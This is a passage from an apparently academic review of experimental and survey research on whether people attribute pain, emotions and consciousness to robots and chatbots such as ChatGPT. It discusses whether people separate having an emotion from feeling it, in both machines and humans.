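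The reasons people give provide some further support. When Sytsma asked participants why a simple robot could not experience pain, they tended to mention that it was metal, mechanical and non-biological. People can be wrong about why they hold a belief, but these participants did name the features that Huebner varied.

### What the robot is for

Jimmy, the simple robot that most people said could see red but not feel pain, had the job of moving boxes. That job requires sight, but a designer would have little reason to make the robot able to feel pain. Participants may have answered on this basis, regardless of whether they thought a metal body could feel pain.

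In two experiments on smells and felt emotions, Buckwalter and Phelan (2013) found that people's willingness to attribute these states to a simple robot depended on what they assumed about its functions. If a company builds a robot to find spoiled food, for example, people have a reason to say that it smells rotten meat, however disgusting the smell. Sytsma and Machery had suggested that people withhold pleasant and unpleasant states from robots, but in these experiments people's willingness did not depend on whether a state was pleasant or unpleasant.

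Buckwalter and Phelan infer that people's answers about Jimmy reveal their beliefs about the robot, not about the nature of seeing and pain. If so, the answers don't show whether people think of both as felt states.

Sytsma had come to prefer the view that people locate pain in flesh, so he did not defend the valence account. The dispute became whether people think Jimmy lacks pain because of his function or because of what his arm is made of.

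An experiment could separate these views by asking people about a robot that protects a damaged arm, favours the other one until a repair and learns to avoid whatever caused the damage. If people judge by function, they should be much more willing to say that this robot feels pain. On Sytsma's account, they shouldn't be if the arm is metal. Jimmy's avoidance of the box that shocked him didn't persuade most people that he felt pain, but avoiding one box is a small part of what pain does in a human life.

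Work on beings without bodies gives the functional explanation some independent support. McLaughlin and Rose, in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, take Buckwalter and Phelan's studies of ghosts and spirits to suggest that people rely on everyday connections between feelings, beliefs and desires even when they imagine someone without a body. A person who thinks that a ghost can be miserable about its unfinished business can't believe that feeling always requires a biological body. People's judgement that the enchanted chair could feel happy or sad supports the same conclusion.

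The functional explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that people attribute emotion to machines without feeling. If people attribute felt emotions to a robot whenever its functions require them, the machines they most readily call angry should also be the ones they most readily say feel angry.

### Quick impressions and second thoughts

Adam Arico, Brian Fiala, Rob Goldberg and Shaun Nichols proposed a model on which people can be drawn towards attributing pain to a robot and still deny it when asked. They call it the agency model. It has four steps:

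1. A person notices a simple cue, such as eyes or a face, movement along a distinctive path, or behaviour that responds to what others do.
2. A fast, automatic process classes the thing as an agent.
3. This inclines the person to attribute a wide range of mental states to it, including beliefs, desires, pains and emotions.
4. A slower, deliberate process draws on whatever else the person believes and may block the inclination before they answer.

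The cues can be very slight. In a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, two triangles and a circle move around a screen, and people readily describe the shapes as wanting and intending things. The model explains both why people describe the shapes this way and why, on reflection, they don't believe that a triangle wants anything.

The model predicts that people will be inclined to attribute every kind of mental state to robots, felt or not. Sytsma points out that Jimmy displays two of the cues, because he responds to instructions and moves in a distinctive way, so people should have been somewhat inclined to say that he was in pain. Most denied it. Defenders of the model reply that participants had time to think and overruled their first impression.

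That reply is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to test with questionnaires, because the fast process can explain why people say a robot feels pain and the slow process can explain why they deny it. Testing the model requires other evidence, such as how long people take to answer. If the model is right, they should be slower to deny pain to a robot with eyes than to one without, even if they deny it to both.

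The model also needs to explain why people, on reflection, stop attributing some mental states to a robot but not others, since most still say that Jimmy sees. McLaughlin and Rose suggest revising it so that thinking about what a robot is made of blocks the inclination to attribute feelings, but not beliefs and preferences. The quick reaction would then be the same for all mental states, and physical make-up would matter only at the later stage.

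People were no more willing to say that Jimmy was angry than to say that he felt anger. If they thought of anger as something like a belief or a preference, this version would fit the emotion-without-feeling claim quite well, because reflection would lead them to deny that he felt anger but still say that he was angry.

### Robots that behave like babies and koalas

If behaviour were all that mattered, people would attribute the same feelings to any two beings that would behave identically in every situation. McLaughlin and Rose tested whether they do. Their robots copied newborn babies, koalas, praying mantises and Venus flytraps rather than adult humans, because adult behaviour, especially speech, is so complicated that a robot that copies it may never exist.

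Participants read that a Japanese company had made robot babies from steel and silicon so that teenagers could practise looking after an infant. The robots cry when pinched, make sucking movements and need nappy changes, and a person could spend a whole day with one without realising it was a robot. One of them, Jane-R, looks and behaves exactly like Jane, a normal two-week-old baby. In the story, a bee stings them both. Participants rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), that Jane-R feels a sensation of pain and that Jane does. Other questions covered itches, warmth and pressure, and parallel stories featured the koalas, mantises and flytraps.

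The 81 people who passed the comprehension checks rated the robots far below the organisms the robots copied. Surprisingly, more people thought that a Venus flytrap has these sensations than thought that the robot baby or the robot koala does, even though the robot baby behaves just like a real baby and a flytrap behaves nothing like one. McLaughlin and Rose suspect that people regard the plant as more like us in what it is made of, but they say this needs testing.

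The study is strong evidence that people don't judge by behaviour alone, but weaker evidence that they judge by material. Every participant rated the robot and the organism one after the other, just after reading at length about how their materials differ, which surely encouraged different answers. The company also designed the robots to imitate. If engineers make a doll cry so that teenagers will find it convincing, the crying is poor evidence of pain, whatever the doll is made of.

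In *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, Caviola (2025) describes a related worry from the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who calls it the gaming problem. An animal that nurses an injured leg is probably in pain, because pain best explains its behaviour. If developers train a machine to mimic that behaviour, the training explains it just as well as pain would. Caviola expects experts to be more alert to this problem than the public, but a story about robot babies built to fool teenagers makes it clear to non-experts too.

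McLaughlin and Rose describe a boy called Art, who develops from a human sperm and egg that scientists built from basic molecules. He is physically just like any other child, and McLaughlin and Rose argue that he would be a person even though he is an artefact. They use the case for a different purpose, but it could help separate the effects of material and imitation on whether people grant feeling. If participants agreed that Art feels a bee sting, this would show that artificial origin alone doesn't stop them from granting feeling. A version in which the scientists built Art to deceive people would show whether an intent to deceive does.

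In a second study, McLaughlin and Rose gave 170 people the same stories, along with the three puzzles that Sytsma and Machery had used to measure how reflective people are. Those who solved all the puzzles were on the whole less willing to attribute sensations to the robots. In Sytsma and Machery's study, people who solved them all were no less willing than others to say that Jimmy saw blue. Together, the results fit the suggestion that reflection makes people less willing to attribute feelings to robots, but not less willing to attribute sight. The effect was small, though, and people who do well on such puzzles may differ from others in many ways, including how much they know about computers.

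Participants in these studies answered questions only about sensations, so the results don't show whether someone who denied that Jane-R feels the sting would also have denied that she was frightened of the bee.

### A colleague called Emma

*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports the largest set of experiments. In five preregistered experiments, 3,455 participants imagined meeting future AI systems that they couldn't tell apart from people in behaviour, appearance or functioning. On average, they rated even the most advanced system about as conscious as an ant, and far less conscious than a chimpanzee or a human.

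Caviola describes what appears to be an earlier version of this research, conducted with Ladak. Participants imagined that, in the year 2200, they had just spent an hour on a video call with Emma, a new colleague who was warm, friendly and in every way like a typical human. They then learned that she was an AI designed to replicate human psychology, and that experts unanimously agreed she had feelings. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated how far Emma, an ant, a chimpanzee, a human and ChatGPT each had "real feelings, emotions, desires, and other internal mental states". Seventy per cent rated the ant higher than Emma.

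Other participants read about an Emma with one further human feature:

| What Ladak and Caviola changed | Rating compared with an ant |
|---|---|
| Participants know Emma for a year instead of an hour | Still lower |
| Emma is an exact digital copy of a human brain | About equal |
| Emma has a robotic body with skin, hair and fluid movements | About equal |
| Emma has a biological body, with a chip that holds a digital copy of a brain | About equal |

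Many participants said they denied Emma feelings because she wasn't biological. In the last version only her brain is artificial, which removes most of that objection, but this made little difference to their answers. Perhaps people who give this reason mean that she lacks a living brain. This would fit Huebner's results for happiness, which people apparently attributed more readily to the robot with a human brain than to the human with a processor.

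In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, a physical body, a copied brain and an emotional bond with the system all raised the ratings, as did being told that experts considered the AI sentient. This last effect seems to have been modest. Caviola reports averages of 8.6 out of 100 for people who were told this and 13.8 for people who weren't, but he says that the information raised the ratings, so he presumably swapped the two figures.

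People don't simply accept a story's description of feelings. In another study that Caviola reports, he and Allen described a "digital human" with exactly the same capacities for suffering and pleasure as a biological one, but participants credited it with only about half as much sentience, meaning the capacity for good or bad experiences. Huebner and Prinz found something similar when they told people about a scientist who switches off an android and erases its program without asking. The android could feel pain in one version and had hopes, fears and other emotional feelings in the other. Participants rated the scientist's action on a scale from 1 (completely permissible) to 7 (morally forbidden), and the averages were 3.1 and 3.2. Either they didn't really believe the android had feelings, or they thought that erasing a being with feelings is more or less acceptable.

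Average ratings for future AI systems were low, but people disagreed widely. Many gave the more advanced systems very low ratings, while others gave them very high ones. In Ladak and Caviola's research, 44% said that AI could never have feelings, 25% thought that it might, and 31% were unsure.

The question about Emma also combines feelings with emotions and desires. Someone who believed that she has emotions but doesn't feel them would have had to give one number for both, perhaps near the middle. The very low average suggests that few people held this view, or that the word "real" discouraged them from expressing it. It doesn't suggest that most people would grant her emotions without feelings.

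### An android copy of yourself

People are much more willing to attribute feelings to a machine that copies them personally. In *Supplemental Materials for “Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will”*, Sytsma and Snater surveyed 886 people from more than a hundred countries, recruited by advertising a free personality test. About half imagined that scientists had scanned them and built an android that looked exactly like them, with a computer simulation of their brain inside. The rest imagined a molecule-by-molecule physical copy of themselves. All participants then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with 25 statements about what the copy would be capable of.

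| Statement about the copy | Android | Physical copy |
|---|---|---|
| It would see colours | 5.61 | 5.66 |
| It would have emotions | 4.40 | 4.79 |
| It would feel pain when injured | 4.25 | 4.88 |
| It would be alive | 4.47 | 4.96 |
| It would deserve human rights | 4.46 | 5.07 |

All of these averages are reliably above the midpoint of 4, so people leaned slightly towards saying that an android with a simulated brain has emotions and feels pain.

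The material still made some difference. People were more willing to say that the physical copy would feel pain, and this difference remained significant after a correction for the number of statements, but the difference for emotions did not. As in Huebner's experiments, flesh seems to matter more for pain than for emotions, but both sets of results are too uncertain to establish this. The story about the physical copy also mentioned that scientists couldn't copy a soul, if there is one, which may have lowered that copy's ratings and made the effect of the material look smaller.

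Unlike most of the statements people have judged about machines, "It would have emotions" doesn't contain the word "feel". If people thought machines could have emotions without feeling anything, we would expect them to accept this statement much more readily than one about pain. The android's average was only 0.15 points higher for emotions than for pain.

It isn't clear why this android did so much better than Emma. The scales differ, and so do the participants, who were 25 on average and came from all over the world. People may also have found it easier to imagine a machine with feelings when they started from themselves. Caviola also reports that answers depend on how researchers put the question. When he and his colleagues asked 750 Americans in general terms whether AI would ever have subjective experience, the median estimate was a 50% chance by 2050. People who give such an estimate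 can hardly think machine feeling is impossible, but they apparently find it easier to accept in the abstract than in a particular machine.

In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, the change to the story that raised ratings most was to describe the AI as having gradually developed from a human while keeping that person's memories and other psychological traits. A machine with this history could have the same circuits and behaviour as one built from scratch. People may think that the human survives the change and can still feel afterwards.

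### Unease, attachment and the robot's job

People's reactions to robots don't always match what they say on a questionnaire. The roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested in 1970 that robots become more appealing as they become more humanlike, until they are almost human and suddenly seem creepy. He called this drop in appeal the uncanny valley. The makers of *Shrek* are said to have redrawn Princess Fiona because children at an early screening found her too realistic.

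The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner argued in 2012 that humanlike robots are creepy because they seem able to feel. If so, a machine that can feel should be unnerving even without a human face. They found that people were more uneasy about a computer that could feel than about one that could plan and act, and were also uneasy about a man who couldn't feel. Gray and Wegner concluded that people regard feeling as essential to humans and out of place in machines.

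This helps explain why participants resist the idea that Emma has feelings, but it isn't evidence that they deny feelings to actual robots. The participants who were uneasy about the feeling computer had read that it could feel. The uncanny valley also has other explanations. McLaughlin and Rose mention research suggesting that a realistic face leads us to expect human movement, and that we are disturbed when the robot moves stiffly. They also note that monkeys react similarly to realistic animations, and a monkey's reaction is unlikely to depend on a theory about what machines can feel.

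A robot's job also affects how people see it. In 2018 the psychologists Xijing Wang and Eva Krumhuber reported that people credited robots built for social purposes with more capacity for emotional experience than robots built for economic ones, but not with more capacity for thought. The functional explanation predicts this, since a companion has more use for emotions than a welding machine does. Physical make-up explains it less well, unless people imagine the companion as softer or more humanlike.

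Caviola expects the same divide among AI systems. People might come to see a digital friend as sentient while giving no thought to an equally advanced system that works in the background. But people can also become attached to machines that have no social role. Soldiers have risked their lives to save bomb-disposal robots and have held funerals for military robots. This doesn't show that they thought the robots could feel, since a sailor can grieve for a lost ship without thinking it could feel.

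### Which results each explanation covers

None of the three explanations accounts for all the findings. In the table, "with reflection" means that the agency model fits only if people revised their first impression through slower reasoning.

| Result | Physical make-up | Function | Agency cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jimmy sees red but doesn't feel pain | Yes, if only feelings require flesh | Yes | With reflection that spares sight |
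| A Venus flytrap does better than a robot baby | Yes | No | With reflection |
| Emma does no better than an ant, even with a copied brain | Yes | No | With reflection |
| An enchanted chair can feel happy or sad | No | Yes | Yes, if its complaints are a cue |
| An android copy of oneself has emotions and feels pain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Social robots have more emotional experience than economic ones | No | Yes | Only if they seem more humanlike |
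| Gradual change from a human raises ratings most | No | No | No |

Physical make-up best explains people's judgments when a story stresses that a machine is unlike us, and function best explains them when a story gives the machine a life in which feelings would make sense. Most people may use both standards and apply whichever the story brings to mind. Or some people may think that feeling requires a living body while others don't, which would explain why ratings of the most advanced machines are so far apart. Researchers could find out by asking the same people about the robot baby, the enchanted chair and Emma. If the second explanation is right, those who deny that the robot baby feels a bee sting should also tend to deny that the chair can be happy.

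## What people say about chatbots and language models

Jimmy, Jane-R and Emma exist only in stories, so participants had to judge them by what the researchers wrote. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers could ask about a machine that many participants had used themselves. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, and it can write fluently about being happy or sorry.

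People judge chatbots much as they judge imagined robots. They readily agree that chatbots can reason and remember, but most doubt or deny that chatbots have emotions or experiences. Few surveys help to establish whether people think a chatbot could have an emotion without feeling it. Two come close, and neither supports the claim that people think this.

### Two surveys about ChatGPT

In July 2023, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 people in the United States to rate whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences, from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). A third chose 1, and people who used ChatGPT more tended to give higher ratings. The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, said in a press release that the other two-thirds think tools like ChatGPT "have some degree of consciousness". Live Science's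 *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* went further and reported that most people believe language models have conscious experiences "just like humans".

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults the same question in July and August 2024 for *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. The last row of this table is calculated from the published figures.

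| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose 1 | 33% | 43% |
| Chose a higher number | 67% | 57% |
| Average rating | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| Average among those who chose a higher number | about 38 | about 37 |

The average fell almost entirely because more people chose 1. Those who allowed some possibility of consciousness gave much the same ratings in both years. In 2024, participants also did a task in which ChatGPT gave them advice. This can't explain the fall, because people who did the task first gave higher ratings (24.2) than those who rated ChatGPT first (18.7). Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the average fell because the two samples differed.

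### How a low average becomes a majority

Suppose 100 people use this scale to rate a pocket calculator, and 40 choose 1 and 60 choose 2. The average is (40 × 1 + 60 × 2) / 100 = 1.6, so as a group they are almost certain that the calculator isn't conscious. But a researcher who counts every answer above the bottom of the scale could report that 60% of people attribute some possibility of consciousness to calculators.

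The ChatGPT ratings were much higher than this, but the headline figures were counted in the same way. In 2024, the 410 ratings averaged 21.51, for a total of about 8,819 points. The 175 people who chose 1 contributed 175 points, so the other 235 averaged (8,819 − 175) / 235 = 36.8. Those 235 people are the 57% in the headlines, and their average rating was closer to "clearly does not" than to "clearly has".

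The median was 6, so at least 30 of those 235 people chose a number from 2 to 6. Given the published mean, median and standard deviation, at most about 35% of the sample can have answered in the upper half of the scale. So most participants did not lean towards saying that ChatGPT is conscious, although most did not rule it out completely.

In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) asked a nationally representative sample of US adults in 2023 whether any existing robots or AI systems are sentient, in the sense of having good or bad experiences. The survey had an explicit "not sure" option. Of the respondents, 18.8% said yes, 42.2% said no and 39.0% were not sure. Together, "yes" and "not sure" make up 57.8%, almost exactly the share who chose a number above 1 for ChatGPT in 2024. The match is partly luck, because the questions and samples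 differed, but it suggests how one survey can find that one in five people believe in sentient AI while another finds that most people do.

The ratings are also ambiguous. A participant who chose 20 might think there is a 20% chance that ChatGPT is conscious, or might be sure that it is conscious, but only dimly. Live Science explained the scale as a measure of confidence, while the press release's phrase "some degree of consciousness" suggests the second reading. Someone who chose 5 to mean "I can't be certain" would then be counted in the headline among those who believe ChatGPT is slightly conscious.

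*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* repeats the headline version of the 2023 result, citing it to support the claim that conversational AI systems "tend to elicit high attributions of consciousness". The average was 25.6 out of 100, which is not high, though experts may think it is too high.

### Emotions rated below consciousness

After the question about consciousness, Colombatto and colleagues asked the same 410 people to rate how capable ChatGPT was of 20 other mental states, from 1 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). Ten concerned intelligence, such as reasoning, deciding and memory. The other ten, which the researchers grouped as experience, were admiration, enjoyment, fear, guilt, happiness, hope, passion, pleasure, relief and resentment.

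Nearly all of the second group are emotions, and the question did not use the words "feel" or "experience". It is therefore a fairer test of the emotion-without-feeling claim than the older surveys, which used the phrases "feeling afraid" or "experiencing guilt". A participant who believed in unfelt emotions could have rated ChatGPT highly capable of fear or resentment and still chosen 1 for conscious experiences.

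On average, people rated ChatGPT 59.4 for intelligence, 21.5 for conscious experiences and only 12.3 for the group of emotions. If people generally thought that chatbots have emotions but no felt states, they should have rated emotions well above conscious experiences, not below them.

The gap between 12.3 and 21.5 doesn't mean much in itself, because the two scales had different end labels. Participants may also have understood "conscious experiences" loosely. Their consciousness ratings rose mainly with their emotion ratings, but also somewhat with their intelligence ratings, so some people may have been thinking partly of alertness or understanding. Still, 12.3 is very low under any interpretation.

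Participants gave ChatGPT fairly high ratings for reasoning, considering and deciding, so a cognitive theorist can't reply as easily as with Jimmy that people thought the machine too simple to make the relevant judgements. But the theorist could still reply that people might think ChatGPT has nothing to be afraid of.

A minority may also hold exactly the view in question without it showing in the averages. The ratings for emotions had a standard deviation of 19.1, so although most people must have given ratings near the bottom of the scale, some gave much higher ones. Counting the people who rated ChatGPT highly for fear or resentment but chose 1 for consciousness would test the claim better than the averages do. This is possible because Colombatto and colleagues have published their raw data and each person answered every question.

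### Intelligence, emotions and trust

The advice task tested whether people who see more of a mind in ChatGPT also rely on it more. Participants chose 40 times which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each choice they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer and could change their own. The advice really came from people who had done the task earlier, so it was right about as often as the participants were (62%). When the advice differed from their choice, participants switched 58% of the time.

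People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent followed its advice more often. Those who credited it with more emotion followed its advice slightly less often, perhaps because they thought an emotional adviser would be less reliable on matters of fact. Ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness were almost unrelated to how often people followed its advice (a correlation of −0.10), and the analysis gave strong evidence against a positive relationship.

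People who gave higher consciousness ratings said they trusted ChatGPT more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but their choices in the task didn't show greater trust. Guessing populations is an unemotional task, and the result could be different for advice about a divorce. Still, it shows that people distinguish between a chatbot's intelligence and its emotions, which fits the older finding that people rate robots higher for agency than for experience.

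### Machine, tool or companion

People's beliefs about chatbots depend partly on how others describe them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 US adults without a background in computing to watch no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. All three videos had the same introduction, conclusion and section on how language models learn from data. Otherwise, one presented language models as machines and explained how they predict the next word, and another presented them as tools and gave tips for using them. The third presented them as companions and said that talking to one is like talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

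Everyone then rated language models on 40 capacities from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). Most of the capacities came from research by Weisman and colleagues that separated body, heart and mind. The ratings again formed three groups, which Chen and colleagues called physiological, emotional and cognitive.

| Group of capacities | After the companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
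| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each but didn't change the physiological ones. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so participants weren't just repeating what they had heard. The machine and tool videos didn't reliably change any of the ratings, possibly because most people already think of language models as machines or tools.

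The half-point increase was modest. Even after hearing in the video that a language model truly cares about them, participants rated its emotional capacities far below the midpoint of 4. They still denied that it had these capacities, though less firmly. Nearly all of the participants had university degrees, so the general public might respond differently.

The name "emotional" is also misleading, because that group included having thoughts, holding beliefs, having intentions, having free will and being self-aware. These items may be why it scored a little higher than the physiological group, so the difference isn't good evidence that people attribute emotions to language models more readily than sensations. Nine months later, in August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the study with 604 new people and a shorter list of ten capacities. The companion video had the same effect, but the five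 "emotional" capacities on the shorter list were those same five, none of which is an emotion. The repeat confirms that the video makes people more willing to say that language models have beliefs and intentions, but leaves open whether the effect on happiness or anger would also hold up.

Pauketat and colleagues came closer to isolating feeling in four experiments with 2,702 people. They described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither, and defined sentient as able to sense and feel. Calling the AI sentient raised ratings of its mind more than calling it autonomous did. It also made people more concerned about how we treat AI. Calling it autonomous did more to make AI seem threatening.

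People evidently infer other mental capacities from feeling. But for the emotion-without-feeling claim to hold, they must infer emotion when they know that a machine governs itself and pursues goals but have no reason to think it feels. Describing an AI as autonomous but not sentient roughly creates this situation, and doing so raised ratings of the AI's mind somewhat. But those ratings combined emotion with cognition, so the increase may only mean that participants thought a self-governing AI was cleverer.

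### What happens in conversation

For *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited people at community fairs, shops, a museum and a university and had them chat for 15 minutes with Jackie, a character on the companion app Replika. Before the conversation, participants rated AI in general on a scale from 1 to 7, giving it 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience. Afterwards, they gave Jackie 3.92 for agency and 2.29 for experience.

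Talking to a machine designed to be a friend therefore did not, on average, make people more convinced that it could feel. Some participants still rated Jackie well above the midpoint for experience, with the highest rating at 5.64. With only 46 participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect, and first impressions may differ from the views of people who have talked to the same companion daily for a year.

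People might also respond to a chatbot as if it had feelings while denying on a questionnaire that it does. Researchers call an attribution implicit when they infer it from behaviour and explicit when people state it. Banks and Li review studies in which the two differ, though they did not measure implicit attributions themselves. In research on robots, for example, people's predictions of a robot's behaviour often don't match what they say about its mind. Implicit impressions that a robot has emotions seem to be an exception, because they did match what people said.

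If this pattern holds for chatbots, questionnaires may miss some attributions of thought but should be a fair guide to attributions of emotion. The evidence for the pattern is thin, though, and behaviour is hard to interpret. Someone who thanks a chatbot may do so out of habit, without believing it has feelings.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of conversations, more than 2,000, but they all come from 115 people, mostly students, who each had 18 short exchanges with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence to about half the participants. For the rest, they varied its cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) in the same way.

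People rated a very warm chatbot 1.3 points more human-like than a cold one on a seven-point scale, but competence made no significant difference to this rating. Competence raised trust by 2.3 points, while warmth raised it by only 0.6. Both kinds of empathy made the chatbot seem more human-like, each by less than half a point.

These results show that a chatbot's manner affects how human it seems, and that people can find one more human-like without trusting it much more. They don't show that anyone thought the warm chatbot was fond of them, since people can call something human-like, such as a wax figure, without thinking it has feelings.

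Another survey asked directly which features of a conversation make a language model seem conscious. According to the summary in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, whether the model reflected on its own thinking and expressed emotion mattered more than whether it showed knowledge. The same feature could make a model seem more conscious to one person and less so to another. This would make sense if some people take "I'm so sorry you're going through this" as a sign of sympathy and others as a line a company wrote to keep them talking.

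In the 2023 survey, people who used ChatGPT more gave higher ratings, but this doesn't show that using chatbots leads people to see minds in them. In 2024, how often people used chatbots such as ChatGPT no longer predicted their consciousness ratings once the researchers took other kinds of AI into account. Using social AI, such as Replika and Character AI, did predict higher ratings. Talking to social AI may lead people to see it as conscious, or people who already think machines could be conscious may seek it out.

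The experimental results are also mixed. Colombatto and colleagues cite an experiment in which reading as few as three of ChatGPT's answers made people credit it with more mental capacities. But in the second study by Chen and colleagues, people who had watched the companion or tool video gave language models lower cognitive ratings if they had first answered factual questions with a chatbot's help. Half of that chatbot's replies contradicted themselves, which may explain the lower ratings.

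### Surveys of whole populations

The survey by Anthis and colleagues is the only one of these to ask about emotions and feelings separately. It is part of a series by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, which surveyed about 1,200 US adults in late 2021, surveyed a new sample in spring 2023, and ran a supplementary survey in mid-2023. Participants rated how far AI systems have various capacities, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much").

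| Capacity | AI in 2021 | AI in 2023 | Language models in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 62.7 | 67.1 | 57.7 |
| Being rational | 51.4 | 53.8 | 48.0 |
| Experiencing emotions | 34.3 | 36.8 | 32.7 |
| Having feelings | 33.7 | 36.5 | 31.9 |

The averages for emotions and feelings always differ by less than one point, and they rose together between 2021 and 2023. This suggests that not many people believe machines have emotions but no feelings. If many did, we would expect a clear gap between the averages.

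This isn't strong evidence against the claim, because the question was about "experiencing emotions" rather than "having emotions", and so has the same drawback as the wording of the older surveys. Respondents to the same survey also rated how far the average digital simulation "has emotions", which avoids this problem. The average answer was 3.22 out of 10, almost the same as the 3.23 they gave when asked whether the average robot has consciousness. Digital simulations and robots are different, so this isn't a proper comparison, but dropping "experiencing" didn't produce noticeably higher ratings for emotion.

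These figures are much higher than the 12.3 that Colombatto and colleagues found for ChatGPT's emotions. Careless answers may explain some of the difference, but not all of it. People who click at random on a 100-point scale average about 50, so more than half of the participants would have had to answer at random to raise an average of 12.3 to 32.7. The survey also removed people who failed an attention check. The two surveys recruited from different sources, and the Sentience Institute's participants saw definitions that mentioned sentient AI, which may have made the idea seem less strange. Comparing capacities within one survey is therefore safer than comparing one capacity's rating between surveys.

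Anthis and colleagues plan to keep repeating the main survey, which matters because the systems have changed so much. The 2021 answers predate ChatGPT, and the 2023 answers are about models far weaker than the ones people use now.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 US adults. The questions covered whether and when AI systems will have subjective experience, who should decide whether they do, and how we should treat them. The survey used "subjective experience" as an umbrella term for consciousness and sentience, so the answers concern felt states in general. Respondents had no way to predict that AI would have an emotion, such as anger, without feeling it.

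The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) surveys thousands of people in more than 70 countries. It found that 36.3% had felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". This figure combines two different things, so it doesn't show how many people thought an AI seemed conscious.

CIP's data are more useful for showing how much views differ around the world. Between 93% and 100% of people in Arabic-speaking regions agreed with a statement that called AI "a well-oiled machine" and denied that it is conscious, compared with 19% to 22% in Southern Europe. People who didn't agree don't necessarily believe AI is conscious, because some may have been unwilling to say they would "always" see AI this way. Most of the other research on chatbots comes from the United States, so the low American averages may not hold elsewhere.

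In the same research, 27.6% said they would rely on effective emotional support from an AI even if they knew it wasn't "genuine". They would presumably be happy to hear a chatbot say it cares even if they didn't believe it.

### Which surveys separate having an emotion from feeling it

None of these studies asked both whether a chatbot has a particular emotion, such as anger, and whether it feels that emotion.

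| Study | What it asked about | Emotion separate from feeling? |
|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and colleagues | Being "capable of" fear, guilt and so on, and having "conscious experiences" | Partly, because no question asked about feeling a particular emotion |
| Anthis and colleagues | "Experiencing emotions" and "having feelings" | In form, but "experiencing" suggests feeling |
| Chen and colleagues | 40 capacities, including "feeling happy" | No |
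| Pauketat and colleagues | Sentience, and a general rating of mind | No, because the general rating mixes emotion with cognition |
| Banks and Li | Agency and experience | No |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Human-likeness, warmth, empathy and trust | No |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | "Subjective experience" | No |
| CIP | Understanding emotions or seeming conscious | No |

The two surveys that came closest to testing whether people think chatbots have unfelt emotions both count against the claim, though neither refutes it. In one, people rated ChatGPT's emotions without the word "feel" and gave very low scores. In the other, they rated emotions and feelings side by side and gave the two nearly identical scores. The other six surveys are evidence about whether people think chatbots have minds or feelings, and their results would have been the same whether or not people believe in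 unfelt emotions.

The distinction between emotions and feelings is no longer confined to philosophy. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude has "functional emotions", without asserting that Claude feels them, as The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?* explains. None of these surveys tested whether the public would understand such a phrase as making no claim about feelings.

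## Whether people think a human emotion must be felt

If people distinguish an emotion from the feeling of it, they should do so when they judge humans as well as machines. Their judgements about humans are also easier to interpret, because nobody doubts that a human can both evaluate and feel. Someone who says that a man is angry but doesn't feel angry can't be reacting to metal, circuits or an engineer's intentions.

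### Taking away the bodily feelings

William James claimed that no fear would remain without its bodily symptoms. He based this on a thought experiment that philosophers call the subtraction argument, in which a person imagines a strong emotion and then mentally removes all the bodily feelings that come with it. James thought that only "a cold and neutral state of intellectual perception" would be left, and he said most people who try it agree with him.

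Some philosophers who have tried it disagree. Martha Nussbaum, for example, writes that if someone's pulse stayed low throughout an episode of grief, we would have no reason to think the grief wasn't real. In *Emotions and the body*, Díaz therefore asked people with no stake in the dispute.

In the first study, 189 paid online participants each wrote down a dangerous, offensive or sad situation and imagined facing it. They rated on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely yes") whether they would be afraid, angry or sad, and Díaz analysed only those who answered 3 or 4. They then imagined the same situation without the bodily feelings, which Díaz listed in James's own words, and said whether they would still consider themselves afraid, angry or sad.

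Of these participants, 77.3% said they probably or definitely would. (Díaz also gives the two answers separately, as 42.8% and 32.4%, but these add up to 75.2%, so one of the figures must be wrong.) The average rating fell from 3.76 to 3.09. Since everyone had first answered 3 or 4, an average of 3.76 means about 76% had chosen "definitely yes". After the subtraction, only about a third did. Díaz concludes from this fall that bodily feelings affect an emotion but are not essential to it. But the scale measured how sure people were, so some may just have become less certain that they would be afraid at all.

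Among participants who thought the emotion would remain, 34% explained their answer by mentioning how they would evaluate the situation, for example that it could end badly, and 28% said that emotions are mental. Of the 43 who thought it would disappear, 31 (about one in six of all participants) gave James's reason, that physical reactions are necessary for the emotion.

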